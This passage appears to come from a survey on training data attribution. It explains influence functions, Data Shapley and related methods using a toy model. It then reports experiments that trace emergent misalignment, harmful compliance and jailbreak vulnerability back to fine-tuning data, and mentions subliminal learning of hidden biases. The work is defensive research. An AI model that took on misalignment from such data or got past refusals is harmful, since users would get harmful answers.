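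The methods are easy to compare on a toy model that predicts the same number for every input. It learns that number by minimising squared error on three examples with labels 3, 6 and 9, so it predicts their average, 6. Without the 9 it would predict 4.5, so the leave-one-out effect of the 9 is 1.5. Without the 3 it would predict 7.5, so the effect of the 3 is −1.5. The effect of the 6 is 0, because the prediction stays at 6 without it.

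### Reweighting one example

An *influence function* estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model alone. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Suppose that training minimises the average loss over $N$ examples,

$$J(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(z_i,\theta),$$

and that there is exactly one minimum, $\theta^*$, which training finds.

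1. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight, so that the parameters $\theta(\varepsilon)$ now minimise $J(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the actual model, and $\varepsilon=-1/N$ cancels the example completely.
2. Follow the fitted parameters. The slope is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(z,\theta(\varepsilon))=0$. Differentiating this at $\varepsilon=0$ gives
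$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*).$$
Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
3. Read off the change in the output $m(\theta)$. By the chain rule it is $-\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$ per unit of extra weight.

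Removing the example changes its weight by $-1/N$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect, the drop in the output, is

$$L_z\approx-\frac1N\,\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*).$$

In the toy model this comes to $(y-6)/3$ for an example with label $y$, or −1, 0 and 1. The true effects are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The estimates are too small because they extrapolate from the prediction's initial rate of change, and the prediction changes faster as the weight falls. With $N$ examples the estimate is $(N-1)/N$ of the true effect, so this error becomes negligible in a large dataset. The harder problem at scale is the size of $H$, which has a trillion entries for a model with only a million parameters. Practical versions approximate the product with $H^{-1}$ without forming the matrix.

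### What the estimate tracks in a deep network

Deep networks break the assumptions of the derivation. They have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so practitioners replace it with a better-behaved approximation and add a *damping* term, a small constant on the diagonal. Even so, influence function estimates can be far from the results of retraining. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the original form performs poorly in practice.

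Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the discrepancy into five parts. Two are ordinary errors: the straight-line approximation, and the approximate calculation with $H^{-1}$. The other three are differences in the question:

- Retraining starts from the initial parameters and may end in a different minimum, while the influence function starts from the finished ones.
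- Damping penalises any move away from the finished parameters.
- More training improves an unfinished model anyway, whether or not anyone deletes an example.

In their experiments the last three were the main causes of the discrepancy. The researchers therefore wrote down the question that the usual formula does answer, and called it the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ denotes the finished parameters, it is the $\theta$ that minimises

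$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction, and $\lambda$ is the damping. With a negative $\varepsilon$, this asks how the finished model would change if somebody made it worse at one example while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to where they were.

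To compare the two questions, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of five image classifiers. The correlation between influence estimates and the change in test loss after retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, though for one network the rank correlation was only 0.52. For logistic regression, which has a single minimum, all five discrepancies were small.

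Later work on language models accepts this reading. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped formula to approximate the PBRF, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as the exact influence for an object other than retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which seems right when the auditor will inspect the results. It is weaker support for claiming that the model would never have learned a behaviour without a certain document, because that claim covers all of training and the PBRF starts from the end of training.

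### One example's effect across many training runs

Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so the same dataset can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's effect as the change in the distribution of outputs over training runs when that example is left out. This change is tiny for one example in a large dataset, which is why the paper calls leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy".

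Suppose the probability of some answer varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting one document lowers its average by 0.001. For the drop to be twice its standard error, an auditor would need about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it. Comparing an influence estimate with one retrained model therefore mostly compares it with noise. This noise may explain some of the poor correlations that Bae and colleagues found, so those correlations don't show by themselves how badly influence functions predict the average effect of a deletion.

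Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a reason to expect influence functions to work without a unique minimum. They consider the exact derivative of the final parameters through a whole training run. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the run settles in a local minimum, and some further conditions hold, this derivative approaches the influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. The result covers runs that are long enough to settle, and large language models may not be trained for that long.

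The change in the average prediction across training runs can miss part of an example's effect. In one toy regression, deleting one data point moved the average prediction most, while deleting another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. An auditor worried about a behaviour that appears in one training run out of a hundred may care more about the second point.

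The marginal question about training data therefore has two versions. The first is what the training procedure would have produced on average without the example. The second is what this particular model would have been like without the example, given the same starting parameters and data order, which *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls single-model attribution. A developer deciding whether to leave a source out of the next model needs the average, while an investigator asking why a deployed model misbehaved needs the single-model version.

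### Two ways to misread a score of zero

Suppose a fact appears in 100 identical documents, and one parameter represents how firmly the model asserts it, from 0 to 1. Each copy adds a squared-error loss that pulls the parameter towards 1, and a squared penalty with the same weight as one copy's loss pulls it towards 0. With $k$ copies, the fitted value is $k/(k+1)$.

The value is 0.9901 with all 100 copies and 0.9900 with 99, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of about 0.0001, and the hundred effects add up to only 0.01. Without any copies the value is 0, so the set accounts for all of the 0.99. Each copy's Shapley share is 0.0099, a hundred times its leave-one-out effect. The copies are redundant, like the two orders to delete a log file, but on a larger scale. An auditor who sorted the training data by influence and read the top few hundred documents might never see any of the copies.

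The other misreading concerns examples that the model fits perfectly. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, derive it for squared error. If $\hat y_i(\theta)$ is the model's prediction for example $i$, the loss and its slope are

$$\ell=(\hat y_i(\theta)-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla\ell=2\,(\hat y_i(\theta)-y_i)\,\nabla\hat y_i(\theta).$$

Putting the slope into the influence formula gives

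$$L_i\approx\frac2N\,\bigl(y_i-\hat y_i(\theta^*)\bigr)\;\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\hat y_i(\theta^*).$$

The bracketed term is the example's *residual*, the gap between its label and the prediction. If the residual is 0, the influence is exactly 0 for every output, however similar the test input is to the training example.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a curve fitted to a few points. They delete a point that the curve passes through exactly and fit the curve again. The curve doesn't move, so deleting the point has no effect even on a prediction right beside it. The influence function correctly gives a marginal effect of zero, though Yang and colleagues count this as a failure of leave-one-out methods. At the minimum, the slopes of all the losses add up to zero. If the slope for the deleted point is zero, the slopes for the others also add up to zero, so the same parameters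 still fit the remaining data best. The same thing happens with the 6 in the toy model.

A training example can have an influence score of 0 and still have contributed to the model. If a large network fits every training example exactly under squared error, all its influence scores are 0, although it learned everything it knows from those examples. Language models use a different loss, whose slope for an ordinary example only approaches 0 as the probability of the right token approaches 1, so their scores need not be exactly 0.

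### Data Shapley

*Data Shapley* applies the Shapley formula to training examples to answer the total question. The value $v(S)$ of a set of examples is now the performance of a model trained on that set alone. The baseline is a model with no training data, so the result depends on what that model does. If the toy model predicts 0 before training, the shares of its final prediction are −0.25, 2 and 4.25. The 6 now has a share of 2, because adding it first moves the prediction from 0 to 6. If the untrained model predicted 6 instead, the gap to explain would be 0 and the shares would be −2.25, 0 and 2.25.

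| | Label 3 | Label 6 | Label 9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Influence estimate | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Data Shapley, untrained model predicts 0 | −0.25 | 2 | 4.25 | 6 |
| Data Shapley, untrained model predicts 6 | −2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Integrated Influence, baseline labels of 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

An exact calculation needs a trained model for each of the $2^N$ subsets. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe the standard shortcut in *Fast-DataShapley*, which is to add examples in a random order, retrain after each addition, stop when further examples hardly help, and average the results over many random orders. They reduce the computation further by treating groups of examples as single factors. With 100 examples in ten equal groups, splitting the credit within one group takes $2^{19}$ combinations instead of $2^{100}$, but that is still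 about half a million, far too many for a large model.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing up each step of the run that actually happened. At step $t$ the model updates its parameters $w_t$ on a small batch of examples. The factors are the examples in the batch, and $v(S)$ is the change in the loss on a chosen test example if only those in $S$ had contributed to the update. For a small step of size $\eta_t$ this change is nearly additive, so each example's share is simply

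$$-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i).$$

A training example whose gradient points the same way as the test example's gradient lowers the test loss. Over all steps, the examples' shares add up to the whole change in test loss during the run, up to the approximation error. Wang and colleagues report that error as under 10% per step for GPT-2. A second-order version reduced it to under 4% and also accounts for interactions within a batch, so identical copies split their credit. The first version adds almost no compute to training, and the second roughly doubles the compute required.

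The baseline for the whole run is the model at its random starting point, but the baseline for each step is the model that the earlier steps produced. Credit therefore depends on the order, as in the walk analysis that banks use. Suppose a model trains on the hundred identical documents one after another, and each closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first gets 10% of the credit and the last about 0.0003%, though retraining-based Data Shapley would give them equal shares. The order also had a real effect. With mathematical text as the test data, general web pages helped during the first few iterations and then stopped, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model having already learned the basics of language.

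For an auditor, the main drawback is that somebody must choose the test example before training starts. If the behaviour is discovered later, the auditor can approximate the shares from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The fast calculation also assumes the simplest training algorithm, plain gradient descent on small batches. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that this calculation doesn't carry over directly to Adam, the popular alternative.

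### Summing influence along a path

*Integrated Influence*, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, is the counterpart of Integrated Gradients for training data. It keeps every training input but replaces its label with a baseline label $\bar y_i$, then moves all the labels in a straight line to their actual values, $\rho_i(t)=t\,y_i+(1-t)\,\bar y_i$. The contribution of example $i$ is the effect of its changing label on the test loss, added up along the way:

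$$I_i=-\int_0^1 \nabla L_{\text{test}}^\top\,H(t)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell_i}{\partial\theta\,\partial\rho_i}\,\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

The second derivative describes how changing the label changes the example's loss gradient with respect to the parameters. $H(t)^{-1}$ converts that into a change in the parameters, and the gradient at the front converts the parameter change into a change in test loss. The contributions add up to the actual model's test loss minus the baseline model's. In practice, Yang and colleagues use a few points along the path and briefly update the model at each one, so the sum is only approximate.

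If we apply the method to the toy model's prediction with all baseline labels set to 0, each example contributes a third of its own label, or 1, 2 and 3. Yang and colleagues show that the influence function is a one-step version of the same calculation, with the model's own predictions as the baseline labels. This explains the result for perfectly fitted examples, whose labels already equal the baseline, so there is no change to attribute.

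Yang and colleagues adjust the trained model until it does badly on the test example, with a penalty that keeps it reasonably good on the training data, and use the adjusted model's predictions as baseline labels. Setting every label to a constant instead would make the path long and the approximation poor. The contributions explain why the actual model does better on the test example than the adjusted model. Each test example has its own baseline, so the sizes of contributions to different outputs aren't directly comparable.

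Yang and colleagues tested the method by training thousands of networks on random subsets of a handwritten-digit dataset and checking how well the summed scores for each subset ranked the resulting test losses. The correlations were all weak, at 0.16 for Integrated Influence, 0.14 for the next best method and 0.10 for influence functions. Integrated Influence had a much larger lead over influence functions on linear regression with noisy training labels and nearly noise-free test labels, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.42. Dividing the test loss completely among the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores predict what a model would do with less data.

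### Removing a whole source

Auditors often want to know the effect of a group of examples, such as everything from one website. The usual estimate is the sum of the individual influences, which can be too small or too large. In the toy model, deleting both the 3 and the 6 raises the prediction from 6 to 9. Their influences predict a rise of only 1, and even their true leave-one-out effects add up to only 1.5, because each example's effect is measured with the other still present and holding the average down. The sum is too large when two documents each contain half of a recipe and the model needs both. Deleting either document removes the ability, so the sum counts that loss twice.

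Bae and colleagues found that in deep networks the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace much of this error to the Hessian, which the influence function holds fixed even though removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. Recomputing the curvature without the whole group and then taking one step towards the new minimum, called a *Newton step*, gives a much better estimate. In the toy model it gives the exact answer, a rise of 3, but each new group needs its own calculation.

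The rescaled version corrects the curvature for one example at a time and adds up the results. For models such as logistic regression, this means dividing each influence by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's *leverage*, roughly the fraction of the curvature it supplies in its own direction. Each example in the toy model has a leverage of 1/3, so the estimates of −1, 0 and 1 become −1.5, 0 and 1.5, which are correct for single deletions. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data in five classification tasks. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the rescaled estimates were close to the actual effect.

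Their proof assumes that different examples overlap little in the directions they affect, which is false for duplicates because they overlap completely. Removing all hundred identical documents lowers the value by 0.99, but their ordinary influences add up to only 0.0098 and their rescaled influences to 0.0099. Rescaling changes little because each copy has a leverage of 1/101.

Two other methods differentiate through training instead of assuming that it reached a minimum. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces one of them, SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. Each later segment of $K$ steps of size $\eta$ multiplies an early example's effect by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$. With 100 steps of size 0.1,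 less than 1% of the effect remains where the curvature is 0.5, but 90% remains where it is 0.01. SOURCE can therefore distinguish a document in the pretraining data from the same document in a later fine-tuning stage, which influence functions can't do. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much compute as an influence function.

MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly by working backwards through every training step, with the initial parameters and the order of the data fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets from the training data of an image classifier and retrained it. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as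 training the model, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such calculation gives predictions for every possible subset of the data. The method also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of examples, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that whether the attribution is valid depends on the training recipe. One workaround is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into the run, which leaves out the effect of the earliest data.

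Both methods still add up individual effects, so neither solves the group problem. MAGIC's accuracy falls when Ilyas and Engstrom delete 20% of the data, and random deletions are an easy test. A random 1% of the data would contain, on average, one of the hundred identical documents, and the model would still learn the fact from the other 99. High accuracy on random subsets is therefore little evidence that a method can predict the effect of deleting a whole source.

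Treating the source as a single factor helps only if the auditor removes it completely. If all hundred copies share one weight $u$, the fitted value is $100u/(100u+1)$, and its derivative at $u=1$ is still only 0.0098. To recover the full 0.99, the auditor has to set $u$ to 0 and retrain, take a Newton step for all the copies together, or integrate the derivative from $u=0$ to $u=1$.

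## What happens when the influential training data are removed

Retraining directly measures the effect of changing the training data, which influence scores only estimate. It is practical for fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a fairly small dataset. Researchers rank the examples by influence, then repeat the fine-tuning either without the top-ranked examples (a removal test) or on those examples alone (an addition test).

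A popular test case is *emergent misalignment*. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Harmless versions of the same data don't have a comparable effect, so researchers know the bad examples are responsible and can ask which of them matter most.

### Removing and adding bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a language model with public training data, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each. A second model graded every answer from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the answers were aligned. The researchers ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a standard way of approximating influence functions in large models, and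 trained twelve models for each change to the dataset.

| Test | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | All the examples | about 45% |
| Removal | All but a random 20% | about 45% |
| Removal | All but the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Removal | All but the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Addition | A random 5% alone | about the full rate, or slightly more |
| Addition | 1% alone | little misalignment |

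Training on 5% of the data, or 295 examples, is enough to misalign the model about as badly as training on the whole dataset. The dataset contains twenty such sets, so removing even the most influential fifth of the data still leaves sixteen. Because of this redundancy, the removal tests alone might suggest that this fifth hardly matters. The same thing happened with the hundred identical documents, though the examples here all have different wording. Together, the examples in the full dataset raise the misalignment rate by at least 40 percentage points, or about 0.007 points each if divided equally.

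Redundancy explains why random removal has little effect, but not why removing the least influential examples raises the misalignment rate. Suppose that once there is enough data, the rate is simply the average strength of the examples. If the average is 45 and falls to 40 without the top fifth, then the top fifth must average 65, because 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 65 = 45. By the same reasoning, the bottom fifth averages 5. Removing the weak examples would then make the model more misaligned, because they dilute the strong ones.

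Paulo and colleagues ran an addition test, in which they trained a separate model on each tenth of the ranking. The top tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the bottom tenth a rate about 20 points lower. If a random tenth gives roughly the full 45%, these rates are about 65% and 25%. The averaging picture therefore fits the strong examples well but the weak ones badly, because the weak ones cause much more misalignment by themselves than we would expect from the removal test. So even if removing an example makes the model worse, an auditor can't conclude that the example is harmless.

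One percent of the data is only 59 examples, enough for about four training steps, but the learning rate takes ten steps to reach its full value. When the researchers repeated the data to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1% recovered most of the misalignment and the least influential 1% barely raised it. So training on 1% of the data seems to have failed to produce misalignment partly because there was too little training, and the choice of examples matters more at this size.

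An example's influence also differs from how bad it looks. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, correctly classified all the examples as unsafe, but removing the 20% it scored most harmful made no significant difference. In another experiment, half the advice was good and half was bad. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly. EK-FAC separated them less well, but filtering with it changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

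The rankings don't carry over well between models. Influence scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores worked, but less well than using OLMo's own. An auditor without access to a company's model could therefore learn only a limited amount about it by computing influence on an open model. Paulo and colleagues add that the scores can't explain why examples matter or how they interact.

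### Habits that survive filtering

Ordinary fine-tuning data are much more varied than a collection of bad advice, so it seems reasonable to expect each of a chatbot's habits to come from a small part of them. Rosser and Lee expected this at the start of their study of OLMo 3, published on the Alignment Forum in 2026. They ran a scaled-down version of the training stage that turns the model into an assistant, using about 25,000 documents. They then picked seven behaviours that became more common during this stage, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

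For each behaviour, they scored every document in several ways, including EK-FAC, a comparison of internal activations, a *probe* (a simple classifier that reads the activations), and a language model acting as judge. They removed the 10% of documents with the highest scores, then the highest 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, with the exception of refusal, this worked no better than removing the same number of documents at random.

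Filtering with the probe for mentions of ethical theories reduced those mentions, but the result was misleading. The retrained model had hardly become an assistant, and it scored like the original model on every other behaviour too. Removing data can reduce a behaviour by spoiling the training, so an auditor should also check behaviours that the filter was meant to leave alone.

The result for feelings is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the documents contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 10% of the documents, chosen for their influence on the model's habit of calling feelings valid, did not make the model do this less. Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training documents, but the model used bold text in as many answers as before.

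The researchers then ran an addition test by training the model only on coding problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal didn't increase. When they added the 25% of documents that the judge or probe had rated highest for refusal, the model began refusing again. Refusal therefore passed both tests, since removing the attributed documents had also reduced it.

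To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture produced emergent misalignment, and they knew the financial advice was the cause. They then used each method to select 6,000 documents to remove.

| How they chose the documents to remove | Bad documents left | Misaligned answers |
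|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0% |

These results also show redundancy, since random removal took out half of the bad documents but lowered the misalignment rate by only a quarter. Which bad documents remain also matters. The activation method left more of them than EK-FAC did but resulted in half as much misalignment.

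The control shows that the judge and the probe can find the responsible documents when those documents form a distinct group, so their failure on ordinary habits is evidence about where those habits come from. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even in the control, so its failure elsewhere may be due to the method itself and is only weak evidence about where the habits come from.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. One is that fine-tuning does teach the habits, but through faint traces spread across nearly all the documents. This would be an extreme form of redundancy, in which every document has a tiny share and none is necessary. The other is that the model had already learned the habits in an earlier stage, as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like data brings the persona out. In that case, the experiment would be leaving out a factor, because it divides the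 credit among only the fine-tuning documents when much of the behaviour comes from earlier data that every retrained model shares.

The coding result fits both explanations, but other evidence favours the persona explanation. Starting the original model's reasoning with "Okay" moved it closer to the fine-tuned model on every behaviour except refusal, and closed the whole gap on some. Filtering also worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, when the researchers started from an earlier version of OLMo that had seen less assistant-like text. They regard the question as unsettled. The low-compute training stage is a further reason for caution, because the model it produced gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model.

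### Where filtering worked

Influence functions usually explain one particular output, so the top documents may merely share its words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output $m(\theta)$ in the influence formula with

$$m(\theta)=v\cdot a(x,\theta),$$

where $a$ is the model's activation on a prompt $x$ and $v$ is a direction in activation space that represents a concept such as "evil". The score still estimates a marginal effect, but the effect is on how strongly the concept is active.

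They tested this on four datasets that each mixed harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones: offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to maths problems. On all four, removing the top-scoring examples made the retrained model substantially less "evil", as graded by a language model, and concept influence did better than ordinary influence functions. In the addition test, training on only the top 10–20% could make the model worse than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples gave a score about ten times higher. The harmless half of that dataset had mostly suppressed the misalignment that the bad half could clearly cause.

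A shortcut scores each training document by how far its activation points along $v$. It is twenty times faster because it needs no gradients, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths data, where the bad examples don't resemble evil text. It measures resemblance to the concept, which predicts influence well only if the bad data resemble the bad behaviour.

Filtering with the shortcut worked well on a real dataset of assistant conversations. Training on all of the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the shortcut rated safest also reached 67, with an evil score of 0.8. All the evil scores are low, so the safety gain is small in absolute terms. Adding the other 95% of the data did not improve measured instruction following, so redundancy can also preserve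 good behaviour when a developer filters heavily.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a problem that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B went through *preference training*, in which each example pairs an accepted response with a rejected one and the model learns to favour the accepted kind. Before this stage, the model refused requests such as one to write false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. Afterwards it often complied, but only if the request included an instruction about format or style, such as the word limit.

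The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's accepted and rejected responses matched this average. The top-ranked pairs had an accepted response that complied with an objectionable request and a rejected response that refused.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78%. Twenty language models had generated the responses, and removing the data from the four worst cut the rate by 84%. The probe did better than a language model judge and a gradient method for the largest removals, but worse than both for the smallest.

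Three differences probably explain why filtering worked here but not for most of the habits in OLMo 3.

- The behaviour first appeared during the training stage that the researchers filtered, so earlier data can't have been enough to produce it.
- The responsible examples had something specific in common, which a probe could detect.
- Other examples pushed the opposite way. At the bottom of Goodfire's ranking were pairs whose accepted response refused and whose rejected response complied. When two groups of examples compete, removing part of one can tip the balance, whereas removing part of a redundant group does nothing.

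A language model judge that reads the training text is less useful for filtering when the harmful examples look innocent. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) started with Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the remainder were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack that searches for text that gets past a model's refusals. Filtering with a language model judge helped less. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems, which few people would have flagged as dangerous.

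Gradient methods are less dependable in *subliminal learning*, where a model picks up a bias from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports inconsistent results across models and biases. Removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole examples, so whether filtering works can depend on the unit an auditor chooses as a factor.

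### Documents that state the answer

People who ask where a model learned a fact often want to see a document that states it. This request differs from both the marginal and the total question, because the model might have known the fact without that document, and documents that don't state the fact can still make the right answer more likely.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text and traced 5,415 facts to passages in that text. They compared their own influence method, TrackStar, with BM25, a keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They scored each method by taking 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that stated the fact, averaged over all the facts. BM25 scored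 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338, so keyword search was clearly better at finding passages that state the fact.

The order reversed when the researchers tested adding passages. They gave the finished model one more training step on each of a method's top ten passages and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. That probability rose by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%.

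This test favours gradient methods, because TrackStar calculates nearly the same dot product of gradients that gives the effect of a single training step. The test also concerns what a finished model would learn next, which may differ from what originally taught it the fact.

Still, some influential passages offer plausible indirect evidence. One passage gave a writer's birthplace as Amsterdam, which supports the answer that his native language was Dutch. Others repeated the answer's words often enough to make them more likely in general. The overlap between influential passages and passages that state the fact grew with model size and training time.

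Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that redundancy can make the documents that state a fact harder to find. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so nothing in its earlier training could have supplied the answers. Then they varied the number of differently worded documents for each fact. For a fact with $N$ documents, they measured the fraction that appeared among each attribution method's top $N$ results. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, this fraction fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout, though the invented names made the documents easy to find by keyword.

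Part of the problem is the loss function. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Bigl(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Bigr).$$

The left side is the gradient that influence methods normally use. At $p=0.99$ it is a hundredth of the gradient on the right, so the tokens the model has learned best contribute almost nothing to the scores, much like perfectly fitted examples. Averaging over a long document then dilutes what remains with many irrelevant tokens.

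Yu and colleagues used the gradient on the right and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. With 50 documents per fact and distractors that imitated the questions' wording, this raised the fraction found by one simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00.

The corrected score seems closer to how strongly a document would affect a model that had not yet learned the fact. It no longer estimates the effect of removing one document, which is tiny when 49 others state the same fact, but it seems more relevant to removing all 50 together. This may be why changing the gradient also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a separate benchmark that tests attribution by retraining.

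*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) is the most controlled test of whether influence functions find the relevant text. The researchers trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then looked only at questions that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences should be the source of the full model's correct answers to these questions, so a good influence method ought to rank them highly.

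The method worked on average, but how well depended on the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the pattern. The best figure was 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and for facts it was 35% with a general corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

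Here BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, unlike in the earlier result, because Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each sentence by its score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared word "Paris" cancels out, which leaves BM25 searching for "France" alone. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked sentences only by their score for the right answer, which is how an auditor would normally use it.

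Removing the sentences also reduced accuracy on facts less than one might expect. The full Wikipedia model was correct on 659 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported. The filtered model was still correct on 398 of these, although the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, and sentences that mentioned either part if that part was not too common. It lost 261 correct answers and gained 158 that the full model had got wrong, a net drop of 3.2 percentage points.

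Removing "Warsaw" from the training text makes the model more likely to answer "Prague" when asked for the Czech capital, which explains some of the gains. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind, and two training runs can differ by chance. Since 158 answers changed in the unexpected direction, some of the 261 losses are probably due to chance as well. The removed sentences did not cause those losses, so the measured success of influence functions may be somewhat too low.

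Two other experiments suggest that the surviving knowledge comes from sentences that mention part of a fact without stating it. *Rewriting History* (2025) looks at facts that a model learned between two checkpoints and repeats that part of the training with edited data. Without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. Removing every mention of either part stopped the learning completely, though this changed far more of the data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found something similar in Persian. After the researchers removed sentences that stated the facts, the model still answered many questions correctly. They had to remove every sentence about a subject to bring the model's score down to that of a model without the Persian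 training.

Keyword search is therefore a good way to find out whether a dataset contains a dangerous instruction, at least if the instruction has distinctive wording. A developer who deletes every passage the search finds will still need to retrain the model and test whether it has lost the knowledge.

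## Credit for reward in reinforcement learning

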